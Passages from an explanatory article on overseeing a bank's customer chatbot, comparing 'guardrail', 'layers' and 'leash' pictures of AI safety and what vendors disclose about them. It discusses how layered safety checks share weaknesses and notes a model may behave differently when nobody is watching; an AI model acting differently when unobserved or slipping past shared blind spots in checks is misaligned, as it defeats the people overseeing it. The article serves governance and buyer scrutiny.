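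Close human oversight takes many staff when there are many conversations. If the bank's chatbot has 10,000 chats a day and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour days. Two people could read 480 chats a day, just under 5%. The bank would have to use a classifier to choose which chats they read, so its human oversight would still depend on software.

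A leash also suggests one animal with one owner. But a developer may train a model, a vendor may build it into a product, and a bank may put that product on its website, where thousands of copies of the model may be answering customers at once. The Australian proposal would have given each duty to whoever could best carry it out, taking into account who had the training data and who could change the system. The government also asked for advice on what duties should apply to open models, which customers can alter themselves. If a criminal runs a copy on their own computer, no cooperative person controls it.

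### What a vendor would have to disclose

A metaphor can make some omissions look odd, though it can't force a vendor to publish anything. A vendor selling "a guardrail" can say only that it exists and how much it stops, and the description sounds complete.

| Picture | What the vendor would naturally disclose | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | That a barrier exists and the share of harmful messages it stops | How many harmless messages it blocks and who has to maintain it |
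| Layers | What each layer checks, which layers share a model or data, and how much gets past all of them | Who acts on a warning |
| Leash | Who watches the system, how much they see and how quickly they can stop it | How the model behaves when nobody is watching |

If a vendor sold layers of protection but advertised only the best layer's result, buyers would naturally ask about the others. A useful answer might be that its two checks missed 40 and 60 of the same 1,000 harmful messages, and that 25 got past both. Only two or three would have got past both if the checks had failed independently, so the buyer would learn that the checks share a weakness. A vendor who offered a leash might say that two employees read 5% of chats within a day and can shut the service down in ten minutes. The bank could then see that this would catch a repeated error about fees but not a one-off fraudulent payment.

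Buyers can get most of this information while still using the word "guardrails". *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to ask what their guardrails miss, what evidence supports them, and what happens when they fail.
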